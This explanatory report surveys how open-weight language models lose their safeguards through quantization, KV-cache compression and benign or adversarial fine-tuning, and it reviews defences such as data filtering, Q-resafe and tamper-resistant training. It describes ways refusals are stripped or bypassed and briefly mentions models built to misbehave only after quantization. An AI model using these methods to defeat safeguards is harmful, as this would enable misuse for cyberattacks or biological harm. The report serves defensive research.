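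In October 2026 Epoch tested what this level of skill can do. Firefox is open source, so a security fix can become public before users receive the updated browser. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks that needed only one click from the victim, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release.

Working from a published fix is easier than discovering an unknown flaw, because the fix shows where to look. But a model that can do this makes any delay between publishing a fix and delivering it more dangerous. The result also shows why a lag of several months may offer little protection, since an attacker only needs a model that is good enough for the job. While only closed models have a skill, defenders have some time to prepare, and the companies that run those models can watch for misuse and block accounts. Once an open model has the same skill, its developer can't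 monitor or block the use of copies on other people's machines.

A model like GLM-5.3 is far too large for a gaming card. The original GLM-5 has 744 billion weights. If GLM-5.3 is the same size, it would take about 420 GB at 4.5 bits per weight, more than five 80 GB H100 processors can hold. Someone could leave most of the model on a laptop's drive, as Flash-MoE does, but at one token per second an agent would need almost 12 days to process a million tokens. Renting is more practical, since $1,000 rents eight H100s for about 62 hours at $2 an hour each. Home computer memory therefore limits what hobbyists can run at home much more than it limits a determined attacker.

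### Why these lags say little about phones

The best open models are getting larger, so how far they trail closed models matters less to people with ordinary devices, which can't run them. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) gives Kimi K3's size as 2.8 trillion weights. Even at exactly 4 bits each, the weights would take 1.4 TB, more than 200 times the memory that one app can use on a 12 GB iPhone.

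How far models on phones trail closed models depends on how good the best small models are and how much they lose when compressed. Epoch's data allow a rough estimate for one case. In May 2025 DeepSeek released an 8B version of Qwen3 distilled from its R1 model. At 4.5 bits per weight, it would take about 4.6 GB, small enough for a 12 GB iPhone. It scored 61 on GPQA Diamond, 74 on MMLU-Pro and 42 on the Artificial Analysis index. OpenAI's o1-mini, a closed model released about eight months earlier, scored 60, 74 and 43 on the same three measures.

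Eight months probably understates the gap. The scores are unlikely to come from a 4-bit copy, and the model had learned from a much larger one how to solve the kind of problem in these benchmarks. It also reasons at length before answering, which is slow on a phone. At 34 tokens per second, the top speed PrismML gives for its 9B model on an iPhone 18 Pro Max, a 20,000-token answer would take almost ten minutes.

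## Safety tests of compressed and ordinarily fine-tuned models

Quantizing or fine-tuning a model can unintentionally weaken its safeguards. Test results for quantized models differ on how often this happens. Some versions lost most of their refusals, many barely changed, and a few refused more. The llama.cpp files that most hobbyists use have done well at 4 bits and above, but one file's result doesn't reliably predict another's. Fine-tuning on harmless data has weakened safeguards more consistently.

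### How testers measure safeguards

Testers usually send a model a standard set of harmful requests, such as the 520 in AdvBench, and count how many it refuses. Some instead report the share it fulfils. They also need to count needless refusals, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on these sets. XSTest tests for these refusals with 250 harmless requests that sound alarming, such as how to kill a process on a computer.

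Another measure, the flip rate, compares answers before and after compression:

flip rate = requests refused before but fulfilled after ÷ requests refused before

The flip rate counts only changes from refusing a request to fulfilling it, so it can be high even when the total number of refusals has hardly changed. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, 2026) gives figures that show this for Mistral-7B. The original model refused 328 of AdvBench's requests. With its KV cache quantized to 4 bits, it fulfilled 50 of those, a flip rate of 15%. But it also refused 44 requests that it had fulfilled before, so the total number of refusals fell only to 322.

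Testers also have to decide what counts as a refusal. A program can search replies for phrases like "I can't", or another AI model can judge them. In *Silent Alarm*, Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) used both methods on a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training. The phrase search found no refusals, because this model usually warns that a request is illegal and then offers an alternative. The judging model scored 35% of the replies as harmful, though that figure may be too high for the same reason.

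### Good text quality, fewer refusals

People who quantize a model often check only that it still writes well. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, asked whether that check is enough. The study covers 51 versions of six models, none larger than about 7B, including a baseline for each model. The compressed versions were llama.cpp files from 8 bits down to 2, and 4-bit models made with AWQ or GPTQ. Kadadekar scored each version's text quality and tested its refusals, truthfulness, bias and resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards.

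The main concern was hidden losses, where refusals fell by at least 10 points while the quality score fell by no more than 2. Kadadekar found nine such versions. The table also includes a tenth, whose quality score fell by slightly more than 2 points.

| Format | Versions | Hidden losses | Largest change in refusals, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 0 | 2.6 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
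| Q4_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 8.2 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 2 | 16.4 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 5 | 3 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 6 | 4 | 51.4 |

The last column uses an AI judge's labels, while the hidden losses come from a separate count of refusals. This is why one Q3_K_S file appears as a hidden loss even though the judge's labels show no change above 8.2 points in that format. By the refusal count, the GPTQ version of Llama 3.2 1B refused 68 points less often, while one of its quality scores rose by 8.5.

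The title's claim is correct in the narrow sense that good quality scores can't justify skipping a safety test. A few counterexamples are enough to show this, and AWQ and GPTQ provide seven. A second AI judge relabelled 11,470 answers and agreed with the first on 90% of them, and its labels changed none of the ten classifications.

One of the study's main results is that, for all 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure, the relationship was positive in some models and negative in others. If the direction in each of the six models were decided by a coin toss, 31 out of 32 pairings would be split this way on average. The result is therefore what one would expect if quality and safety were unrelated, or if each model had too few versions to reveal a relationship. The study doesn't show that they are unrelated, and Kadadekar doesn't claim that it does.

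The quality measures were also undemanding. Two, BERTScore and ROUGE-L, measure how closely a text resembles a reference text. Rounding a model's weights shouldn't improve its writing by 8 points, so the compressed models' output may have differed in style from the originals', or the models may have been run with different software or prompt formatting. A mathematics test or a measurement of divergence might have revealed some of the losses these measures missed.

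Kadadekar also looked for warning signs inside the models. Earlier research had linked refusal to a single direction in a model's internal activity, but that direction was almost unchanged in every AWQ and GPTQ version tested, including those that had largely stopped refusing. The wording of the replies was a better warning sign, because models that refused less often also began their remaining refusals in more varied ways. An index based on this wording flagged all ten dangerous versions, but Kadadekar had tuned it on the same data.

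### Is 4-bit quantization more than noise?

A 4-bit model differs from its original by a small error in nearly every weight. Other errors of the same size might affect refusals just as much. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested this on three chat models of 3B to 4B parameters.

Kaya first measured how much the results vary when a model has hardly changed. The 8-bit versions predicted text almost exactly as the originals did, yet the judge labeled their answers differently on 3% to 10% of requests. The changes went in both directions, and the overall rates moved by no more than 1.2 points. A single changed answer is therefore weak evidence that compression weakened a model's safeguards. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) concludes that compression "systematically degrades guardrails" and illustrates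 this with one such change, in which a small Qwen model refused to write a phishing template at full precision but wrote one at 4 bits.

Kaya found that compressing models to 4 bits moved two test results in opposite directions. Qwen2.5-3B gave harmful content in 24.2% of cases, up from 18.0%, when the test supplied a compliant opening to its reply. Llama-3.2-3B fulfilled 34.8% of jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0%, when it wrote the whole reply itself. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either test.

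To find out whether the pattern of errors mattered, Kaya built models with altered errors. The four-weight block used earlier to explain rounding shows how:

| Version | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.12 | −0.33 | 0.07 | 0.70 |
| 4-bit | 0.10 | −0.30 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Mirror image | 0.14 | −0.36 | 0.04 | 0.70 |
| Shuffled | 0.15 | −0.33 | 0.05 | 0.73 |
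| Half-size | 0.11 | −0.315 | 0.085 | 0.70 |

The mirror image reverses every error, and the shuffled version assigns the same errors to different weights. Kaya made three shuffled versions of each model and three with random noise of the same overall size. The next table shows the percentage-point change in harmful replies.

| Version | Qwen2.5-3B, reply already begun | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak prompts |
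|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | +0.7 | −1.3 |
| 4-bit, plain rounding | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Mirror image | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Average of six random versions | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| llama.cpp Q4_K_M | −1.2 | +2.5 |

Unlike real quantization, the random versions produced an average change close to zero, and reversing the errors reversed the estimated change. In these two cases, quantization therefore did more than add noise, and the size of the errors alone does not explain its effect. Half-size errors lowered Llama's rate by 5.8 points while barely affecting its predictions, so a perplexity check would probably have missed the change. However, nothing Kaya measured could predict which files would change.

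The evidence for the two changes is stronger than the evidence for their cause. Neither mirror image had a significant effect by itself, and Llama's three shuffled versions averaged −4.8 points, almost half the real change. The size of Qwen's change is also uncertain. The estimate from human labels is 19.4 points, with an uncertainty range of 6 to 33, and Kaya did all the human labelling.

The 4-bit version of Llama also refused harmless requests written like jailbreaks more often, by 5.7 percentage points, so it had not become better at recognising harm either.

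### Why tests of quantized models disagree

Most studies find little change at 8 bits. By the judge's labels, no Q8_0 file in Kadadekar's study changed its refusals by more than 2.6 points, and none of Kaya's 8-bit versions changed significantly once the analysis allowed for the number of tests. Results at 4 bits vary much more:

| Study | 4-bit method | Change in refusals of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
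| Kadadekar | Q4_K_M | At most 2.7 points in either direction |
| Kadadekar | AWQ and GPTQ | Losses of up to 68 points |
| Prosvirnin and colleagues | NF4, the format used in QLoRA | Gains of 0.4 to 3.5 points in four ordinary models |
| Twagirayezu and Mitra | GPTQ | From a loss of 6.6 points to a small gain |

The choice of method explains only part of this. In Kadadekar's tests, the refusal rate of Llama-3.2-3B fell 23 points with AWQ and 21 with GPTQ. In Kaya's tests of the same model, AWQ made no clear difference, and the share of harmful requests the model fulfilled fell 5 points with GPTQ. The two researchers used different prompts, and probably different software and calibration text (the sample text that guides the rounding). Calibration text can have a large effect. In the clinical study by Twagirayezu and Mitra, a 4-bit Llama-3.1-8B lost 0.4% of its score on one medical exam when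 they calibrated it on Wikipedia, and 49.6% when they used questions from that exam's training set.

The choice of model can affect safety more than compression does. Before any quantization, the five models in the clinical study refused between 10.2% and 74.9% of 450 harmful medical requests, a gap larger than any change that quantization caused. The two models that refused least had never had instruction tuning, so they had few safeguards to lose, but the other three still ranged from 37% to 75%. Of these three, Qwen2.5-7B best preserved its medical exam scores at 4 bits, but its refusals fell from 168 to 138.

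Refusal counts may also miss a weakening of safety that has not yet affected behaviour. Prosvirnin and colleagues examined which words a model was internally ready to use just before it replied. In three Qwen3 models compressed to 4 bits, words linked to compliance became relatively more common for dangerous prompts, although the models refused slightly more often and gave harmful replies no more often. The researchers interpret this as a smaller safety margin, and if they are right, harder tests should eventually show it.

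These studies concern accidental changes, but researchers have also shown that someone can share a model designed to behave normally at full precision and misbehave only after a user quantizes it.

### Repairing a quantized model

In *Q-resafe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) developed a way to restore safeguards after quantization. They give the same prompts to the original model and the quantized one, then train the quantized model to prefer the original's replies to its own. They change only the weights that matter most to safety, and round the changes so that the model stays at low precision.

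They tested the method on two older models. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, which fulfilled 0.3% of harmful requests before quantization, they report these rates:

| Precision | Q-resafe | AWQ | LLM-QAT | AQLM | QLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 1.6% | 10.5% | 15.1% | 17.1% | 41.7% |
| 4 bits | 1.8% | 17.4% | 16.9% | 18.5% | 42.3% |
| 3 bits | 5.9% | 29.5% | 25.4% | 28.6% | 67.3% |
| 2 bits | 12.4% | 38.6% | 36.9% | 40.1% | 82.0% |

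Chen and colleagues attribute the losses to quantization, but rounding is unlikely to be the whole cause. AQLM, LLM-QAT and QLoRA all involved further training on ordinary conversations. Most of their loss at 4 bits was already present at 8 bits, where rounding errors are tiny, so the training probably caused much of it. The sharper losses at 3 and 2 bits are easier to attribute to low precision. AWQ involves no such training, and its 10.5% rate at 8 bits conflicts with the small effects that other studies found. Elsewhere, the researchers report a rate of 42.4% for 4-bit AWQ, but they measured it with sampling settings that raised the original model's rate to 25.1%.

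The repair worked well and took 1.2 hours on a graphics processor. Training all the weights on the same preferences worked about equally well but took two to eight times as long, so the main benefit of selecting weights was speed. For AWQ, the researchers used a simpler repair that kept the most important weights at 16 bits. Keeping their usual 60% of the weights at 16 bits would give an average of 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2 bits per weight, and the model would lose most of the benefit of compression.

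*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) also protects selected weights and tests the quantized models in Korean and Arabic as well as English. Most of the other safety tests described here used only English, although compression tends to do more damage in other languages.

### Quantizing the KV cache

Quantizing the KV cache leaves the weights alone but rounds the model's working memory of the conversation, including the user's request. Xu and colleagues tested this on 11 models from 3.8B to 72B, keeping the weights at 16 bits. These are the flip rates for six of them on AdvBench:

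| Model | 8-bit cache | 4-bit | 3-bit | 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.2% | 90.3% | 80.6% | 80.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 2.7% | 15.2% | 17.1% | 80.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.6% | 4.8% | 43.7% | 98.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.2% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 58.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 91.8% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 50.0% |

Across all 11 models, on both AdvBench and a second set of harmful requests, HarmBench, 8-bit caches flipped at most 10% of refusals, and 2-bit caches flipped between half and nearly all. Between those levels, the share flipped depended more on the model than on the number of bits.

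Even 8-bit formats differ in accuracy. In vLLM, one 8-bit cache format flipped 30.3% of Qwen's refusals and another flipped 7.1%. Both are floating-point formats, which use some of their bits to cover a wide range of values, leaving fewer for precision. The less accurate one, E5M2, keeps only two bits for the digits of each number.

Xu and colleagues describe the damage as silent because it may not show up in perplexity. In their clearest example, Mistral-7B with a 4-bit cache, perplexity rose by only 3% while 15% of refusals flipped, though new refusals made up for most of those flips. The largest collapses usually did show up in perplexity. Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 6.5 to about 45,000 at 4 bits, a sign that the model had largely stopped working. It also refused 97% of XSTest's harmless requests, up from 5%. A model in that state seems unlikely to give useful help with anything harmful, although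 human reviewers mostly agreed with the automatic labels on a sample that included its replies.

Several models refused more harmful requests with a 3-bit cache. On HarmBench, Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate rose from 65% to 77% and Mistral-Small-24B's from 63% to 78%. But Llama became less able to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Its needless refusals on XSTest rose from 8% to 30%, and it no longer refused 12% of the HarmBench requests it had originally refused.

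The researchers trace the losses to large values in the cache. One very large value widens the steps between levels for all the numbers that share its scale, so the numbers that carry the refusal signal can end up rounded to only a few levels, just as a large weight reduces the precision of its block. In Qwen2.5-7B the problem was concentrated at the start of the network. Keeping the cache for the first two layers at 16 bits cut the flip rate from 90.3% to 1.9% and made the cache only 7% larger. For Gemma-2-9B at 2 bits, giving every 64 numbers their own scale cut the flip rate from 91.8% to 2.7%.

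PrismML found that a 4-bit cache barely changed its Bonsai models' output probabilities, which is encouraging for phone users, but that comparison did not measure refusals.

### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023) that ordinary training data can weaken safeguards. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca, a widely used set of everyday instructions and answers, and the model's rate of harmful replies rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. Chen and colleagues reported a similar rate, 15% to 17%, for the same model after LLM-QAT at 8 and 4 bits, although the two studies used different test requests.

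Later studies found the same effect with other data. In *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), Llama-2 and Mistral models fulfilled more harmful requests after training on school mathematics, film-review sentiment or computer code. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) reports weaker safety across several categories of harm after training on harmless instructions. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) extends the result to audio models, where the damage depended on the design of the audio encoder. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) cites replications across several families of open models. Some used LoRA, which freezes the original weights, so freezing them doesn't prevent the problem.

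*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises several explanations that researchers have proposed. One is that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply. Almost every reply in a dataset like Alpaca starts by helping, so training on it could make a model more likely to start its replies to harmful requests the same way. Another is that safeguards depend on a small share of the weights, which training for a new task can overwrite. A third, called elasticity, is that pre-training involves so much more data than safety training that further training easily pulls a model back towards its earlier behaviour. The similarity between the new examples and those used in safety training also seems to matter.

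Researchers disagree about whether safeguards occupy a small, separate part of the weights. Seth and colleagues cite work that could not cleanly separate the changes that affect safety from those that affect ability. If that work is right, repairs aimed at a few "safety weights" will either miss some of the damage or undo some of what the model learned from fine-tuning.

### Remedies for fine-tuned models

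Seth and colleagues divide more than 30 proposed remedies into four groups, which differ in what the user needs to have:

| Remedy | What the user needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Patching the weights | The fine-tuned model, plus reference models with and without safety training | A repaired model within seconds |
| Constrained training | The original model and the fine-tuning data | A new fine-tuned model after hours of training |
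| Unlearning | Examples of what the model should forget and what it should keep | A retrained model |
| Steering | Any model, plus measurements of its internal activity | Corrections while the model runs, with no repaired file |

Patching uses the same arithmetic as merging. The user subtracts the weights of a model without safety training from those of a model with it, which gives roughly what the training changed, and adds some of this difference back to the fine-tuned model. A hobbyist could patch someone else's fine-tune, but usually only the person who did the fine-tuning can use constrained training, because few others have the data. Unlearning may only suppress harmful behaviour. Seth and colleagues cite a study in which light fine-tuning brought it back.

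Several recent proposals constrain fine-tuning to preserve a model's safeguards. *Unforgotten Safety* treats the loss of safeguards as a form of forgetting and uses methods designed to help models keep old skills while learning new ones. *Learning to Stay Safe* adjusts the strength of the constraint during training. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) limits changes to both the weights and the model's internal activity, and compares the result with ordinary fine-tuning and five other defences. The comparison also measures how well each model learns its new task, because a defence could preserve safeguards by preventing the model from learning.

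A higher refusal rate after repair isn't necessarily an improvement, because the model may also be refusing harmless questions. *SafeTune* therefore reports needless refusals separately from its safety score, which averages refusals over seven sets of harmful requests.

None of these studies shows how many of the fine-tunes on Hugging Face have weaker safeguards than their parent models. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) started from about 2,700 labelled derivatives of four small models but tested only 14 models from two families. It favoured well-documented models and deliberately included some that their makers had made unsafe. A random sample would give a better estimate of how many fine-tunes have weakened safeguards.

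## Experiments on protections meant to survive modification

Anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply remove the safeguards that its developer added late in training. Bengio and colleagues point out that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to do this, and are concerned with highly motivated attackers. Some developers therefore assume that the safeguards will fail and look for other precautions. Before release, they can build the most dangerous version of the model themselves and test what it can do. They can also leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data, or try to make the weights resist harmful retraining. Leaving knowledge out has the best experimental support so far, though the main experiment covers only small models and one subject. Most attempts to make weights resist retraining have failed quickly in independent tests.

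### Building the most dangerous version first

Developers used to estimate the risk of a release mainly by counting the harmful requests the model refused. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this measures the released model, while a determined attacker would alter it first. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, they trained private copies to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They skipped AI self-improvement, the third danger OpenAI tracks, because the model was far from a worrying level and a little more training was unlikely to change that.

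The researchers assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of perhaps seven figures in dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They simulated this attacker using OpenAI's own training software. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its scores on general tests. The researchers then trained it further on biology problems, with a web browser available, and on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions.

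The researchers compared the results with those of open models and of o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below "High", its internal danger threshold. In biology, a model reaches High if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

| Tests | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against open models |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, four OpenAI tests | One point better on one, worse on three | Level or slightly ahead on three, clearly ahead on one |
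| Biology, four tests run with the non-profit SecureBio | About equal on average | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Cybersecurity | Equal or worse | Not compared |

The extra training helped much more in biology than in cybersecurity. Most of the biology gain came from the model no longer refusing and using the browser better. Neither change mattered for hacking, because the original model had never refused those tasks and had failed at them through general weaknesses as an agent, such as misjudging time limits and abandoning promising approaches. Without hints, no model completed any of the five simulated network attacks. More attempts would have helped with the competition puzzles, but the researchers estimated that solving 75% of the professional ones would take 367 attempts per puzzle.

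OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model had not reached High capability in either field, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Wallace and colleagues wrote that the release might add slightly to the biological abilities of open models but would not substantially advance them.

The researchers did not give the rival open models the same dangerous training as gpt-oss, so they underestimated what an attacker could do with those models and overestimated how much gpt-oss would add. Correcting this bias would only strengthen OpenAI's conclusion. The finding that gpt-oss stayed below High is less certain, because a better-equipped attacker might get more from the same weights. The training sets were fairly small, the agent software was simple, and the researchers did not try training the model on the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of pre-training.

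### How long the verdict stays valid

A finding that a model is below a danger threshold can become wrong even though its weights never change, because people keep finding better ways to use and train them. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai says it made from GLM-5.2's base by post-training alone, shows how much a base model can still be improved. A worst-case test of GLM-5.2 in June 2026 would have been accurate in August only if the testers had anticipated that work.

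OpenAI also concluded that gpt-oss adds little to what anyone can already download, which is more likely to hold as stronger open models appear. But if every developer relies on this argument, the total risk can increase with each release. Suppose the best open model scores 40 on a test of dangerous ability, and developers may release anything that scores up to 4 points higher. After ten releases, the best open model could score 80, although each release passed. Wallace and colleagues warn of this themselves and say that developers should also consider absolute risk. In the opinion article *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel call OpenAI's approach a "moving target" and object that it rests on internal rules without outside oversight. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks and presented no comparable tests.

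The standard of comparison has already risen considerably in cybersecurity. In August 2025, neither o3 nor any version of gpt-oss could finish a simulated network attack unaided. By October 2026, GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks in Epoch AI's test. The tasks differ too much to measure the increase, but a model described as "no worse than existing open models" can now be far more capable of cyberattacks than when OpenAI used the argument.

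Published tests of this kind remained rare into 2026. In the journal version of their paper, which appeared that March, Casper and colleagues wrote that gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model they knew of whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. They worry that developers who test only the unmodified model have a reason to add superficial safeguards that do little beyond improving the score.

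Thinking Machines Lab has since run a similar test on two open models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the company trained copies to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on cybersecurity and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The copies remained comparable to existing open models. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling and reached similar conclusions in their own areas. The post describes training for compliance only, with no equivalent of OpenAI's extra training in biology and hacking, so the results are better evidence of what the models could already do than of what a well-funded attacker could train them to do. The post also gives no scores, and its conclusion is again relative to other open models. The company acknowledges that this kind of finding is "important but not sufficient" and says its approach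 will have to change as its models approach the frontier.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a more general standard written jointly by Z.ai and the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI, argue that an open model should trigger concern at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because its developer cannot add controls later. They also note that nobody has yet defined risk thresholds specifically for open-weight models. Testing methods are unsettled too. The UK AI Security Institute favours giving auditors full access to a model, since they cannot assess modifications by sending it questions. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an agenda for safety research, lists the rigorous estimation of worst-case behaviour as an open problem.

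### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Developers can use a worst-case test to decide whether to release a model, but the test doesn't protect the model after release. Removing text about dangerous subjects from the data before pre-training could, because an attacker can't uncover knowledge the model never learned.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the idea by training several 6.9B models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. One was trained on all the text. For the others, the researchers removed documents related to biological threats. A program first searched every document for listed terms such as "pathogen" and flagged those with enough matches, about 8% of the pre-training documents. In the stricter version, the researchers discarded every flagged document. In a milder version, a small language model checked the flagged documents again in the last stage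 of training and cleared nearly half of them. This second check kept more ordinary science and required less than 1% of the computing used to train the model.

The researchers measured dangerous knowledge with questions about related but harmless biology. Multiple-choice tests can exaggerate such knowledge because the options can give away the answer. On the original set, always picking the longest of four answers would have scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a second version in which the model never saw the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. Outside biology, the researchers found no loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

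The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, using up to 10,000 training steps and about 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models showed substantial resistance, lasting more than ten times as long as models protected by the best post-training methods. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid one of those methods but had no effect on the filtered models' dangerous knowledge. This matters for hobbyists, whose harmless fine-tuning can accidentally weaken refusals. Quantization can't restore the missing knowledge either, because rounding a model's weights adds no facts to it.

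The likely reason is that fine-tuning teaches a model unfamiliar facts only slowly, as Gekhman and colleagues found. The 305 million tokens were also less than a thousandth of each model's pre-training data. The results show that this much training was not enough, not that a filtered model can never learn the material.

The runs were also fairly cheap. They took about 17 hours on two H200 processors, or 34 GPU-hours, which comes to about $136 even at $4 per GPU-hour. The attacker OpenAI imagined, with at least $1 million, could pay for them more than 7,000 times. The result is therefore not evidence of protection against a government or a well-funded group.

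### When the prompt supplies the missing facts

Filtering keeps facts out of the weights, but the model can still use those facts when they appear in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and asked them with and without the relevant summary in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they were given the summary. The Ukrainian question-answering system also relied on relevant text supplied in the prompt.

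The researchers reply that a person can find any information a search tool can, so the model may add little. This argument is convincing for isolated facts but less so for a capable model that can explain a difficult paper or combine several. The experiment used small models that were not competitive even for their size.

Circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of a harmful subject, partly addressed this weakness. Filtered models with circuit breaking failed the questions even when the prompt contained the answer. But no combination of protections withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information. Adding false biology to the training data didn't improve on filtering and often increased the filtered models' scores.

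How thoroughly a developer filters training data seems to matter a great deal. OpenAI cut several biology-related datasets by about half when it trained gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues found no visible effect. After they removed refusals from both models, gpt-oss did as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose data had not been cut this way. This is weak evidence because the two models differ in other ways, but it makes sense that halving the data would have little effect. If 40 documents state a fact, removing half leaves about 20, which is still plenty to learn from, while a filter that catches 95% leaves two.

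Some dangerous abilities may be impossible to filter this way. Thinking Machines suggests that biology suits filtering because much of it rests on specific experimental findings, which a model learns from particular documents, but cautions that a strong model might still work out what the filter removed. Cybersecurity looks harder to filter because finding a flaw in a program and fixing it take much the same knowledge. A developer who removed that knowledge would probably also make the model worse at programming, one of the main reasons people download these models.

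Filtering also forces a developer who wants to keep the knowledge for trusted users to train a second model. AE Studio (2026), a software and safety research company, has worked with Anthropic on a method called GRAM that avoids this. GRAM directs specified kinds of dangerous knowledge into separate modules during training, and the developer deletes those modules before releasing the weights. AE Studio's press release reports that one such model matched several models trained separately, and that the knowledge stayed out when simulated attackers tried to train it back in. The release gives neither the size of the models nor the amount of retraining they withstood, so readers can't compare these claims with the results of *Deep Ignorance*.

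### Training a model to resist training

Filtering has to happen before pre-training, so it is no use for a model that already exists. Tamper-resistant training tries to protect a finished model by changing its weights until harmful fine-tuning no longer works well. The developer solves one optimization problem inside another:

choose w to minimise: ordinary loss(w) − λ × harmful-task loss(w′)

where w′ = the weights a simulated attacker gets by training w for k steps

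The simulated attacker adjusts the weights to lower the loss, the error that training tries to reduce, on a harmful task. The developer looks for starting weights from which the attacker still does badly after k steps, while the model keeps its ordinary abilities. The constant λ sets the balance between these two aims. The method takes a lot of computation because every adjustment by the developer requires a simulated attack. If each attack lasts 50 steps, 1,000 adjustments take 50,000 extra steps.

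Peter Henderson and colleagues tried an early form of this in *Self-Destructing Models* (2023). They trained a small language model that could still learn to identify people's professions from biographies but had great difficulty learning to identify their gender. In 2024 Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues applied the idea to much larger models in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They reported that their method, TAR, could preserve safeguards through hundreds of steps of fine-tuning.

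A protection that survives k steps of fine-tuning may only make the attack take more steps. If each step of ordinary fine-tuning closes 1% of the remaining distance to the attacker's goal, 500 steps close 99.3% of the original distance. If resistant training cuts the rate to 0.01% per step, 500 steps close only 4.9%, and the defence looks excellent. But 50,000 steps still close 99.3%. The developer can simulate longer attacks, but each added step takes more compute. The simulation also covers only certain ways of training, and a real attacker may choose another.

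Later tests cast doubt on the early claims. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) that modest changes to the test could make a seemingly durable defence fail. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their own comparison because it was costly and delicate. They cite two earlier evaluations in which it resisted fine-tuning poorly, made the model's writing less fluent and harmed unrelated abilities. According to the Singapore Consensus, the best methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous material withstand several hundred steps of fine-tuning. At the pace of the *Deep Ignorance* runs, 500 steps on a 6.9B model would take 1.7 GPU-hours and cost about $7.

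Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) argue in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that a model protected against fine-tuning usually still contains the harmful knowledge it gained in pre-training, so an attacker may not need to fine-tune it to reach that knowledge. Using simpler methods that were already well known, they raised the rate of successful attacks on protected models from below 10% to between 16% and 96%, depending on the case.

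The defences are difficult to compare because researchers test them so differently. Even the number of steps can mislead, since an attack with fewer steps may use more text. An attack of 500 steps, each with eight examples of 512 tokens, uses about 2 million tokens, while one of 100 steps, each with 64 examples of 2,048 tokens, uses about 13 million. *TamperBench* (2026) describes the result as a crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation. It offers a common set of tests and applies nine kinds of tampering to 21 open models, some with special defences. It also checks whether each model is still useful, since a defence can prevent misuse simply by ruining the model.

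A new project by Base Labs (the research arm of the AI hosting company Baseten), Hugging Face and Goodfire (a company that studies the internal workings of models) may add to this work. According to TecnoAndroid's *AI*, an Italian news report, they plan to publish methods for training, evaluating and monitoring the safety of open-weight models. So far this is only a statement of intent. Base Labs' *Our research agenda* promises a "safety stack" for open models, but the problems it names are hidden trigger words and censorship, which discourage organisations from using a model. Fixing those problems might not make a model any harder to misuse.

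### What a hobbyist can do

The experiments assume very different people on the other side:

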